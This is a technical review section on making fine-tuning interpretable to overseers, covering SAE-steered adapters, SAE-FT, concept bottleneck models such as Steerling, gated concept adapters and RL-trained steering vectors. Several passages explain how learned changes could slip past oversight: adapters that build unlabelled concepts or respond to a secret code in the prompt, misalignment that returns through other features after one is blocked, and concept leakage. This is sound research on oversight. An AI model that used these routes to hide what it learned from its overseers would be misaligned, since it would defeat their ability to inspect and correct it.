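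The MMLU gains in the FSRL paper most likely come from answer format. Cho and colleagues found that forcing the 2B model to reply with A, B, C or D raised its MMLU score from 51.5 to 55.19, while their learned steering added only another 0.36. The gains are therefore poor evidence that the adapter improved or preserved knowledge.

The GSM8K score for the 2B model does match. The adapter cut it from 53.45 to 7.05, but full fine-tuning cut it to 4.40, so the drop at that size may come more from the training recipe than from the adapter. The 9B model scored 0.00 with the adapter and 77.78 with full fine-tuning.

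An ablation in the paper's appendix suggests that making the features readable may itself have hurt performance. An earlier 2B adapter reached almost the same preference loss (2.60) and still scored 44.05 on GSM8K. It steered 360 features per token, allowed negative feature values, and used an SAE whose features had no published labels. Ferrao and colleagues changed the SAE and the rule on negative values together, so it is unclear which change hurt performance.

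### Is it a fair diagnosis?

Ferrao and colleagues respond to the complaint about performance by calling FSRL "a diagnostic tool rather than a competitor to full fine-tuning". A developer could train an adapter on a preference dataset, use it to see what the dataset rewards, and fix the data before the real training run. One pass over the data took about 50 minutes on a single GPU, and sorting the labels cost about $20.

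This is a reasonable use for a model that nobody would deploy, but it requires the adapter to satisfy the data in roughly the way that full fine-tuning would, and the two clearly arrived at different solutions. Full fine-tuning with the SimPO loss raised the 9B model's AlpacaEval score from 51.1% to 72.4%, according to the model card, though under a different setup from Ferrao and colleagues'. The adapter trained with the same loss produced gibberish.

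The adapter shows that formatting is one way to satisfy this preference data, but it leaves open how much the fully fine-tuned model relies on formatting. Ferrao and colleagues leave a comparison with model diffing to future work.

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, also looked for the features that separate preferred from rejected answers in UltraFeedback, but without training an adapter. Their method counts which features are more active in preferred answers to similar prompts, then turns down the unwanted ones as the model writes. Of the 50 features ranked highest for turning down, 34 concerned the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, and only one concerned structure. In a random set of 50 features, 15 concerned the flow of conversation. Both methods showed that manner counts for more than content, but the adapter results pointed to formatting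 and the DSPA results to tone, which is another reason for caution.

DSPA did much less damage. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by a language model, its gain was 107% of that from DPO (a common way to train weights on preference pairs) in Gemma 2 2B and 95% in the 9B model, but only 53% in Qwen3-8B. On AlpacaEval, it made the 9B model slightly worse.

### Keeping free weights close to existing features

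A developer can also use features as a softer constraint. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) describes LoRA adapters that start from SAE directions. The adapters reached a safety rate of up to 99.6% on Gemma 2 9B, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. But an adapter that starts from labelled directions can move away from them during training unless it is constrained to stay close to them.

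Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, use a penalty to do the holding. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, makes it better at classifying such photographs but often worse at unusual versions of them, such as artistic renditions of the same objects. Their method, SAE-FT, lets every weight of the image encoder change but compares its output with the original encoder's. For each image, let r₀ and r be the old and new output vectors, and let s₀ and s be the SAE's feature lists for them. The training loss is

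L = classification loss + λ₁ ‖(r − r₀) − D(s − s₀)‖² + λ₂ (1/p) Σ |sₖ|

where p is the number of features and the sum covers only features that were inactive for that image in the original model. The λ₁ term penalises any change that the features cannot express, and the λ₂ term penalises bringing in features that were not active before. Strengthening or weakening an already active feature costs nothing under the λ₂ term.

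For example, the original CLIP mistook a picture of a pirate ship for a schooner. The "schooner" feature was the most active and the "pirate ship" feature came second. SAE-FT kept both features but swapped their order, which corrected the answer.

The table compares SAE-FT with a plain penalty on ‖r − r₀‖², which does not use features. "Unexplained" is the share of variation in the model's output that the original SAE does not reproduce.

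| | ImageNet accuracy | Average on four shifted versions | Original features kept | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 | 100% | 0.22 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 19% | 1.28 |
| Plain penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 67% | 0.23 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 78% | 0.25 |

SAE-FT and the plain penalty both clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, and Morelli and colleagues call the difference between them marginal. Nearly all of the benefit comes from keeping the output close to the original model's. The features add some control over what changes. This helped more on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs that the original model handled badly, where SAE-FT scored 38.1 on shifted images and the plain penalty scored 34.7.

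The last column matters most for an overseer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the old SAE did worse than if it had output only zeros, so its labels no longer described the model. SAE-FT keeps the labels usable, but its penalty only discourages changes, and about a fifth of the features still changed. The penalty also covers only the encoder's final output on training images, so the model could behave differently on images unlike those.

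### A concept that the dictionary lacks

An SAE has a fixed list of features, and training may teach a model something that isn't on the list. Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge that FSRL cannot discover new concepts, but say that its vocabulary stays stable in return, whereas anyone comparing two models must worry whether the SAE still fits the changed one. Some comparison methods avoid this problem by learning new features.

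A concept missing from the list can still enter the adapter, which makes the problem worse. The 2B model's SAE has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, and their directions span the whole space, so the adapter can produce almost any change by combining enough of them. If training requires a concept that has no feature of its own, the adapter can build it out of others, and the overseer will see familiar labels that have nothing to do with it. The sparsity penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out, since 95 features per token still allow many such combinations.

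The adapter also takes x itself as input, including whatever the SAE fails to capture, so it could learn to act only when an unlabelled pattern is present, such as a secret code in the prompt. An overseer would see the features change on those prompts, but would have to find the prompts first.

### Labels that mislead

The labels came from an automated procedure, and Ferrao and colleagues had no scores for their accuracy. They did check how a language model had sorted the labels into categories. One of them sorted 300 labels by hand for each category and model. The language model had found only 23 of the 67 style labels this person counted for the 9B model, so the 9B experiments may have missed roughly two thirds of the style features. For the 2B model, it had found 69 of 94. Even under pessimistic assumptions about features wrongly included in a category, style features had about 22 times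 as much effect per feature as alignment features in the 2B model and 3 times as much in the 9B model.

This check compared two readings of the same labels, so it could not show whether the labels were true. The sample answers give some reason to doubt them. For questions about Broadway, the names of US states and music from the 1920s, the most strongly raised feature was always one labelled as legal terminology, and one labelled as mathematical notation also ranked near the top. The answers contained words without spaces between them, but no legal language or equations. Nobody could have predicted the missing spaces from the labels.

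A steering method may work for reasons other than those its feature labels suggest. Cho and colleagues used RL to train a small network that picks one feature to raise at each token. Steering with this network raised the 2B model's score on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, from 41.46 to 49.12. Picking features at random, under the same rule about which ones were available, raised it to 46.96.

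### Training around a blocked concept

The interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that when an overseer finds an unwanted feature, blocking it and training again tends to fail. Its example is a model that trains on arithmetic solutions written in pirate slang. A developer who wants the model to learn only the arithmetic could remove the "pirate" direction from every update. But imitating the text still requires pirate slang, so training keeps pushing the model to produce it, and the model eventually learns to represent it another way.

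The style-masked FSRL adapters are a small test of this. Switching off style features in the finished 9B adapter raised the loss from 2.46 to 3.21. When Ferrao and colleagues blocked the same features from the start, training still reduced the loss to 2.62, which is 96% of the original improvement. Other features had mostly replaced the blocked ones, though some of these may also have been style features, since the sorting missed many. With style features blocked, the 2B adapter reached a loss of 3.90, or 70% of its original improvement.

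Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, ran a more direct test on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give bad financial advice, for instance, and looked for SAE features that had shifted. They kept those that could cause misbehaviour when they steered the original model and reduce it when they steered the misaligned one. Then they repeated the fine-tuning with an extra penalty:

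λ · max(z − z₀, 0)²

Here z is a chosen feature's activity and z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text. The sign is reversed for features that misalignment makes less active. Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, the penalty cut general misalignment by 93%, while performance on the narrow task the model was supposed to learn fell by only 4%. But the misalignment came back with much longer training, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that it had moved to other features or layers.

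Blocking a feature can work for a while, so a developer who stops training early may benefit. But the behaviour can later return by another route while the blocked feature still looks inactive. In FSRL, everything the adapter does has to pass through the same list of features, so an overseer could at least see that other features had become active, though not necessarily what they were doing.

Goodfire does not conclude that developers should give up on shaping training from the inside. In one experiment, it used a probe, a small hallucination detector, as the reward in RL. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, so training could not defeat it by altering the activity it read, and it kept working through billions of tokens of training. In separate experiments, Goodfire changed how updates flow through a model, and training has yet to bypass some of those changes.

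### Answers to the four questions

FSRL stores everything learned in training in the adapter's matrix and thresholds, as long as the model and the SAE stay frozen. A person can list the features that the adapter steers on any text, but can't read the rule that determines the steering or rely on the features' labels. For the 2B model, the adapter recovered 92% of full fine-tuning's improvement in preference loss. On AlpacaEval, recovery was negative for the 9B model because full fine-tuning improved the answers and the adapter made them much worse. AlpacaEval recovery for the 2B model is unknown because Ferrao and colleagues did not report a score for the fully fine-tuned version.

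SAE-FT changes all the weights of the image encoder, and its penalty doesn't guarantee how much of that change the features describe. An overseer can compare feature activity on each image before and after training. Recovery on ImageNet was 112%, but a penalty that used no features did nearly as well.

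## Learning confined to a read-out layer of named concepts

FSRL steers labelled features in the middle of a model, so later layers can still change how a feature affects the answer. Developers can avoid this by putting the labelled units just before the read-out layer, which computes the output from the model's internal activity. If they freeze everything else and train only a linear read-out, all the model learns is a list of weights.

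### A decision that can be checked by hand

Suppose a company wants to flag abusive comments. It has a frozen model with detectors for three concepts, each of which gives a value between 0 and 1: insults, threats, and quotation of somebody else's words. Training sets one weight per concept and a constant, and the system flags any comment that scores above zero. A user then writes a comment that reports an insult they received:

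| | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Threat | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Quotation | 0.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Score | | | −0.1 |

The system leaves the comment up, and the table shows why. Without the quotation, the score would be 1.1 and the system would flag the comment. An overseer can also read the rule before it is applied to any comments. If training had given a large positive weight to a fourth concept, "mentions a religion", the overseer would easily see that in the list.

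But a read-out can use only what the frozen model already represents. If the insult detector responds equally to an attack and to a joke between friends, no choice of weights will separate them.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers trained concept read-outs, somewhat more flexible than the linear one above, on RoBERTa, an older language model, to recognise 28 emotion labels in short comments. They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare emotions as much as common ones. With RoBERTa frozen without further training, the read-out scored 0.38, against 0.52 for full fine-tuning without concepts. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the emotions before freezing it, the same kind of read-out scored 0.51, but this put the learning back into weights that nobody can read. The read-out itself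 therefore lowered the score very little, and most of the gap came from what the original frozen model didn't represent.

### Building the concepts in from the start

Another option is to train the model with named concepts from the start. Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020, in which a network first predicts a set of concepts chosen by people, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe a looser version for language models. Their company, Guide Labs, used it to train Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Steerling is a diffusion language model that learns to restore hidden tokens and writes by filling in blocks of 64. The concept layer also works in ordinary models that predict the next token.

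Just before the read-out layer, the concept module splits each token's vector h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers about 33,000 named concepts. Each has a learned direction Kᵢ and an activity kᵢ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model works out for itself, and ε is the remainder. The read-out layer scores each candidate token y by multiplying h by a vector W_y, so the score splits the same way:

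score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

This resembles the comment table, but with more rows. For each token, the finished model keeps only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones, so an overseer has at most 160 rows and a remainder to inspect.

### How the concepts get their names

SAE features are labelled after they are found, but Guide Labs fixed its concept names before training, using a pipeline it calls Atlas. A language model attached roughly 500 million free-form tags to 44 million short passages, and Atlas grouped these tags into the 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts and labelled the entire training corpus of about 11 billion passages.

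Madsen and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well different names fitted words typical of a concept. Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and decoys from related concepts averaged 2.72 or less. These ratings are decent evidence that the names suit the word lists, but they don't show whether a unit inside the model consistently matches its name.

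The labels record that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token. The module therefore computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once among the passage's hidden tokens:

p = 1 − Π (1 − kₜ)

For three tokens with activities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes p towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

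### What stays outside the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues define ε as whatever the two sums leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original h, even if every concept is meaningless. To counter this, they randomly delete parts of ε during training and train the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss. They also tried removing ε altogether, but kept it because capability suffered too much without it.

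To measure how much the concepts carry, they compare sizes:

concept share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

Each term in the formula is one part's total contribution to a token's score. Steerling's share was 0.876, but the formula counts named and unnamed concepts together. If named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder contribute 6, 1 and 1, the share is 0.875. The share is the same if they contribute 1, 6 and 1, although a person could then read only an eighth of the prediction.

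The layers that compute h, which hold about 96% of the parameters, also stay opaque. An overseer might learn that a concept such as "legal advice" made a word more likely without learning why the model activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that the model responds when someone strengthens a concept. After the main training run, adding a concept's direction to the model's activity failed to activate about a third of the concepts at any strength. Extra training on such interventions raised the presence of the intended concept in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 and fluency from 0.97 to 1.06, both on a scale from 0 to 2. Before that extra training, asking for the concept in a prompt had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for fluency.

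### What happened as compute grew

To find out what the concepts cost, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They fitted the best loss at each budget C to a curve of the form

loss = a · C^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster. Adding concepts moved α from −0.060 to −0.070 in the next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in the diffusion models.

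The curve is steeper for concept models because the smallest ones start at a disadvantage that shrinks as they grow. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module holds about 89% of all the parameters at the ten-million-parameter size but only 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues rightly don't conclude from the curve that concepts make models improve faster.

The results support a narrower claim, that the penalty didn't grow over the range tested. They are weaker evidence of its size at eight billion parameters, because there is no model of the same size trained on the same data without concepts to compare with Steerling. Steerling's loss of 2.72 was close to the 2.61 forecast from small models, but those models had concepts too, so the forecast shows that the loss was predictable without showing that the concepts added little to it.

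Comparisons with other models can't settle it either. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2) and behind Llama 3 8B (60.0) and LLaDA 8B (61.8), a diffusion model without concepts. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction training, Steerling was further behind LLaDA, at 33.6 against 54.7 on six benchmarks. None of these models is close to today's best, so any claim about frontier models is an extrapolation.

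Concept quality improved with compute on all four measures that Madsen and colleagues tracked. Three appear below. The fourth, the error in detecting concepts, stayed at 0.002 throughout.

| | Forecast from small models | Steerling before instruction training | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept share, named and unnamed | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and its top tokens (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
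| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

Overlap matters because a contribution that belongs to a named concept can show up under an unnamed one. Steerling seems to do better than the forecast here, but it did much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second forecast, which treats model size and amount of data separately and fits the small models better. Overlap also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, and instruction training raised it again. The claim that models become easier to understand with scale is weakest on this measure.

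Instruction training, the part of this work closest to ordinary fine-tuning, was supervised and kept the concept losses. It didn't confine learning to the concept module. Madsen and colleagues propose using RL to reward a model for the concepts it relies on, but they haven't tried it.

### Concept adapters at several layers

Ranjbar and colleagues add concepts to models that already exist. Their gated concept adapters read the activity h at several layers, and the final prediction has to go through what they read. At each layer the adapter computes

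z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

c = W₂z + b₂

gated c = c · σ((W₃c + b₃) / τ)

The gate σ, between 0 and 1, can shut a concept off for one token and leave it open for another, and τ sets how sharply it switches. The system then takes a weighted average of each concept over the tokens in the text and adds up the results. A concept's contribution to a label is its activity multiplied by the label's weight for that concept and by the weight of the concept's layer. The emotion model has 56 concepts at each of 12 layers, or 672 in all.

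Nobody chooses these concepts in advance. Extra penalties encourage the model to use few concepts per text and avoid duplicates. After training, two language models suggest names based on the phrases that activate each concept, and a third picks one. In an automated audit of 300 concepts, 65% of the names passed a strict check. One that failed was "Politics", the name given to a concept whose evidence was mostly about sport, including knee injuries and the Champions League.

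The comparison below includes adapters with the same architecture but without the penalties. AG News is a set of news stories in four topics.

| | Emotions (macro-F1) | AG News (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no concepts | 0.523 | 94.8% |
| Concept adapters, trained along with the model | 0.459 | 94.4% |
| Same adapters without the penalties | 0.451 | 94.1% |
| Concept adapters on a fine-tuned, then frozen model | 0.509 | 95.1% |

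The penalties did not measurably lower performance, and on AG News they reduced the average correlation between concepts from 0.45 to 0.20. The emotion scores fell because every prediction had to go through a narrow path, and the scores for rare emotions fell most. The audit covered only adapters trained with the penalties, so it can't show whether the penalties made concepts easier to name.

The concepts affect the predictions. For the comment "Lol! But I love your last name though. XD", the model assigned amusement a probability of 0.87, which fell to 0.11 when the main supporting concepts were removed. On average, removing the ten most supportive concepts lowered a label's probability by 0.28, compared with 0.001 for ten random concepts. But the drop was even larger, at 0.37, for the adapters without penalties, so this test can't distinguish readable concepts from unreadable ones.

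In one experiment, Ranjbar and colleagues confined the learning to the read-out. They froze a trained model that detects toxic comments and trained only a multiplier for each concept dimension and label, plus a small correction to each label's constant. They wanted to make the model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. Swapping one group for another shifted the toxicity score by an average of 0.45 before this training and 0.24 afterwards. The F1 score for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

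With 40 dimensions and seven labels, there are at most 280 multipliers, few enough to print on a page. They are still hard to interpret because the model merges its layers before applying them. A multiplier for dimension 7 therefore scales the seventh concept of every layer at once, and those concepts can have quite different names.

Predicting words is harder than choosing among a few labels. When Ranjbar and colleagues had a Qwen model fill in a missing verb through concepts, it ranked the right word first 50.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% without concepts, and in the top ten 80.9% of the time, compared with 86.8%. An average of 546 of the 768 concepts were active on each example. A sum with that many terms is exact but impractical for a person to check term by term.

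### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept can also pass on information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. The table would still correctly report how much the unit raised a word's score, but the overseer would be wrong about what the unit stood for.

This is possible because activities are continuous. A unit might take values near 0.8 for men's sport and near 0.9 for women's, and a later layer could learn to use the difference. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage by comparing the model's version of a concept, Ĉ, with the true label C:

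I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

The function I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and Y is the correct answer. The unit leaks if it reveals more about Y than the true concept does.

Leakage can make a model look better than it should. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy beyond the best achievable from the true concepts. It also warns that correcting a leaky model's concepts by hand can make the model worse. In the sports example, a person who sets the unit to exactly 1 erases the hidden signal that later layers were using.

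Researchers can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples, so that the labels no longer describe the inputs. If a model retrained on them still does well, its concept layer must be carrying information other than the named concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this and a related test and found strong leakage in a design whose final layer reads continuous activities.

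A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero (0.0017, against 0.05 to 0.11 for the others). That model predicts its answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts could not leak information into the answer.

One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before computing the answer, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised bottleneck. Steerling keeps continuous values. For much of its training, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's own concept activities with the true labels, which made any code hidden in those activities unreliable. They phased out the replacement in the later stages so that training would match normal use, but this also removed the protection.

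None of the four quality measures would reliably catch leakage in Steerling. The detection loss applies to whole passages, and under the formula for p, once one token has an activity near 1, the loss barely constrains the other tokens' activities. The exact values of those activities could therefore carry other information. Rewarding a model for using approved concepts, as Madsen and colleagues propose, would create an incentive for this kind of leakage.

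### Too weak to help or too strong to work

Sceptics of training for interpretability argue that deep learning works because training can organise a network's knowledge in whatever way is effective, which is probably not how people would organise it. In their view, pushing the network gently towards human concepts leaves it about as messy as before, and pushing hard makes it much less capable. One pessimistic estimate is that making a model usefully sparse takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. People who build such models answer that they have hardly tried to make the training efficient, and that even a weak model would be valuable if somebody fully understood it.

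Steerling's scaling results are only limited evidence against the sceptics. The penalty stayed modest and most concept measures improved, but the module constrains the model only lightly. It doesn't restrict what the layers before it compute, it supplies three unnamed concepts for every named one, and it uses ε to return whatever the concepts leave out. The one time Madsen and colleagues tightened the constraint, by removing ε, they judged the loss of capability too large, which is roughly what the sceptics would predict.

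Whether the gentle version is too weak to help depends on how much the named concepts contribute to each prediction, and we can't tell that from the pooled concept share. Publishing the named share separately, at several model sizes, would test the dilemma much better than another loss curve.

It may be possible to constrain a network with little loss of performance by choosing a structure that suits the task, since a constraint hurts only if it stops the network from organising its knowledge well. Ranjbar's results fit this. Using concepts barely reduced performance on four clearly separate news topics, but reduced it much more on 28 overlapping emotions. Open-ended text is surely more like the emotion task.

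### Answers to the four questions

Training a linear read-out on a frozen model changes only the read-out's weights, so a person can inspect everything learned in that training by reading them, to the extent that the concept names are accurate. The amount of performance lost by restricting training this way depends on what the frozen model already represents, and in the emotion experiment the loss was large.

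Training Steerling also changes the layers before the concept module, so the module doesn't hold everything the model learns. A person can read the named concepts' contributions to each token, subject to leakage, but not the unnamed concepts, the remainder or the computation that produced them. The loss of performance at eight billion parameters is unknown because there is no matching model without concepts to compare it with.

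Gated concept adapters hold everything learned in training only when the underlying model stays frozen. About two thirds of the concept names passed the audit. Adapters trained along with the model reached 88% of full fine-tuning's score on emotions and over 99% on news topics. Ranjbar and colleagues don't report RoBERTa's scores before training, so the share of fine-tuning's improvement that the adapters recovered can't be calculated.

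## Learning confined to one added vector per layer

Developers can train a constant vector for each layer, which the model adds to that layer's output. This recovers much more of the performance than a read-out of named concepts does, but the vectors have no labels. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used RL to train one such vector per layer on mathematics problems while keeping all the model's weights frozen.

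### How the training works

At the end of each layer ℓ, the model adds a trained vector to the residual stream:

h' = h + s_ℓ

Each layer has its own vector, which is the same for every token of every text. The vectors start at zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so there are 131,072 numbers to train, which Sinii and colleagues put at about 0.0016% of the model's size.

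For each problem x, the model writes N answers. An answer y earns a reward r of 1 if it gives the correct result inside a box, and 0 otherwise. Training then compares each reward with the average for that problem and moves the vectors in the direction

average of a(y) · ∇ log π(y | x), where a(y) = r(y) − (r₁ + … + r_N) / N

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So RL of this kind has to start with problems that the base model sometimes solves, no matter which parameters are being trained.

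The table shows models trained and tested on the same set of problems. GSM8K contains school word problems and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Model | Test | Base | Vectors only | Full RL | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 92% |
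| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 92% |

The near-zero base scores exaggerate how much the models learned. The scorer counts only boxed answers, and a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions will often leave out the box, so some of the gain probably comes from learning to box answers.

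*Think small*, a poster on the same method by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, reports averages over six mathematics benchmarks for seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. Recovery was about 95% or more for six of the models and 68% for the other, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Reading a vector by the words it favours

To find out what the vectors had learned, Sinii and colleagues used the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It compares a vector from any depth with u, the vector that the read-out layer uses to score a given token, as though no more layers followed:

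similarity = (s · u) / (‖s‖ ‖u‖)

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means the vector pushes towards that token. For each layer, Sinii and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to group the 50 closest tokens into themes.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on GSM8K, the vector at layer 30 favoured words meaning "because", "therefore" and "however" in several languages. At layer 17 the tokens included "correctness", "answer" and "deriving". At layer 2 they were programming terms such as "toString" and names such as Antonio and Switzerland. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the names appear because GSM8K problems are stories about people and places, and that the middle layers check each step of the reasoning.

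These explanations are plausible, but the logit lens can't confirm them. Only one layer follows layer 30, so the words the lens gives for that layer's vector probably mean roughly what they seem to. After layer 2, 29 more layers process the vector before the model produces a word, and Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the logit lens misleading. Also, a language model asked to find themes in 50 tokens will usually find some, and running the same procedure on random vectors would show how often.

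### Testing one layer at a time

Better evidence comes from Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, who trained a vector at a single layer and then tested what it did. These are the averages on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 27:

| What RL trained | Average | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 14.3 | |
| Vector at layer 0 | 35.1 | 71% |
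| Vector at layer 14 | 40.0 | 87% |
| Vector at layer 26 | 36.9 | 77% |
| Vector at layer 27, the last | 29.4 | 51% |
| Vectors at all 28 layers | 42.9 | 97% |
| All weights | 43.8 | 100% |

A single vector of 3,584 numbers, halfway up the model, therefore recovered 87% of the gain from training every weight.

The last layer's vector is the easiest to understand, because only the read-out follows it. According to the logit lens, its closest token was "To". Sinii and colleagues then measured how the vector changed the model's predictions on 1,000 problems and found the largest increases for "To" as the first word of the answer. They also removed the vector and started the base model's answers with "To". Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. Presumably "To" leads into something like "To solve this, we first need", and the model then works through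 the steps.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. When the model always output its most likely next token, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than adding the vector, probably because the vector also affects every later token, where it no longer helps.

The vector at layer 26 passes through one more layer, which applies attention and then an MLP. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points in that layer to see which part mattered:

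- When the vector skipped the whole layer, it did only about as well as the last-layer vector.
- When it skipped attention but went through the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain.
- The rest of the gain came through one attention head (attention consists of several heads working in parallel). The vector changed what this head passed on, without affecting which tokens it read from.

A new vector trained between attention and the MLP scored 38.8, which supports the conclusion that most of the gain comes through the MLP. The vector made "To" more likely as the first word, but it also made the model write "calculations" where it would have written "solution", and made line breaks and Python comment markers more likely. In Llama, about 70% of the gain remained without attention, and no single attention head accounted for the rest.

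### Why the best vectors are the hardest to read

The last layer's vector, which amounts mostly to one word, recovered about half of the gain. The vectors in the middle of the model recovered far more, and Sinii and colleagues couldn't trace their effects to particular components. The main difficulty with the method is that although an overseer knows exactly where the change is, most of its effect occurs in later layers that the training did not change.

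A simplified MLP neuron shows how a constant can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose the neuron outputs ReLU(z − 1), where z measures how strongly some pattern is present, and the vector raises z by 0.5 everywhere:

| z before | Output before | Output with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The vector switches the neuron on only where the pattern was already nearly strong enough. A real model has thousands of neurons in each layer, and each layer passes its altered output to the next. In the Qwen experiments, the change an early vector caused at later layers was nearly at right angles to the vectors trained at those layers, so an overseer can't decode an early vector by assuming it works by reproducing a later one.

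Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the Instruct version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the Instruct model worse, by 34% of the gain from its own vectors. Both sets had helped the models they were trained on, so someone who inspected only the vectors' values, without running them in the Instruct model, could not have known which set would harm it.

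Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, provide further evidence that the later layers do much of the work. They first trained models fully with RL, then trained vectors on a frozen copy of the original to imitate the result. Fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output, while LoRA and full training of the same layer worked at any depth. Cai and colleagues then let the strength of the vector vary with the token:

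h' = h + b · σ(a · h)

Here b is the added direction, a is a second trained vector, and σ sets the strength. Making the addition depend on h helped at all four late layers tested, but extra parameters without that dependence did not. Near the output, too few layers remain to adjust a constant vector to its context, so the adapter has to make that adjustment.

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images by removing noise in steps. One of them, SD3.5-M, had learned through RL to write requested words legibly in its images. Meral and colleagues fitted 188 vectors to the original model so that its outputs matched those of the RL-trained one. The vectors contained nothing about any particular request, yet they recovered 94% of the improvement in legibility.

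Meral and colleagues steered the model but had its image part use the frozen, unsteered model's representation of the text. Only 20.5% of the gain remained. The same substitution in the fully RL-trained model left 26.4% of its gain. Both models therefore seem to improve in the same way, through how the image part uses the text.

### Several vectors can do the same job

Cai and colleagues found that more than one set of vectors can solve the same task. After training one vector per layer, they trained more sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. On a science test with a small DeepSeek model, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%. In an earlier test by Sinii and colleagues, however, vectors at right angles to the originals never matched them at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That test changed one layer at a time, while Cai's changed several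 together, which may explain the difference.

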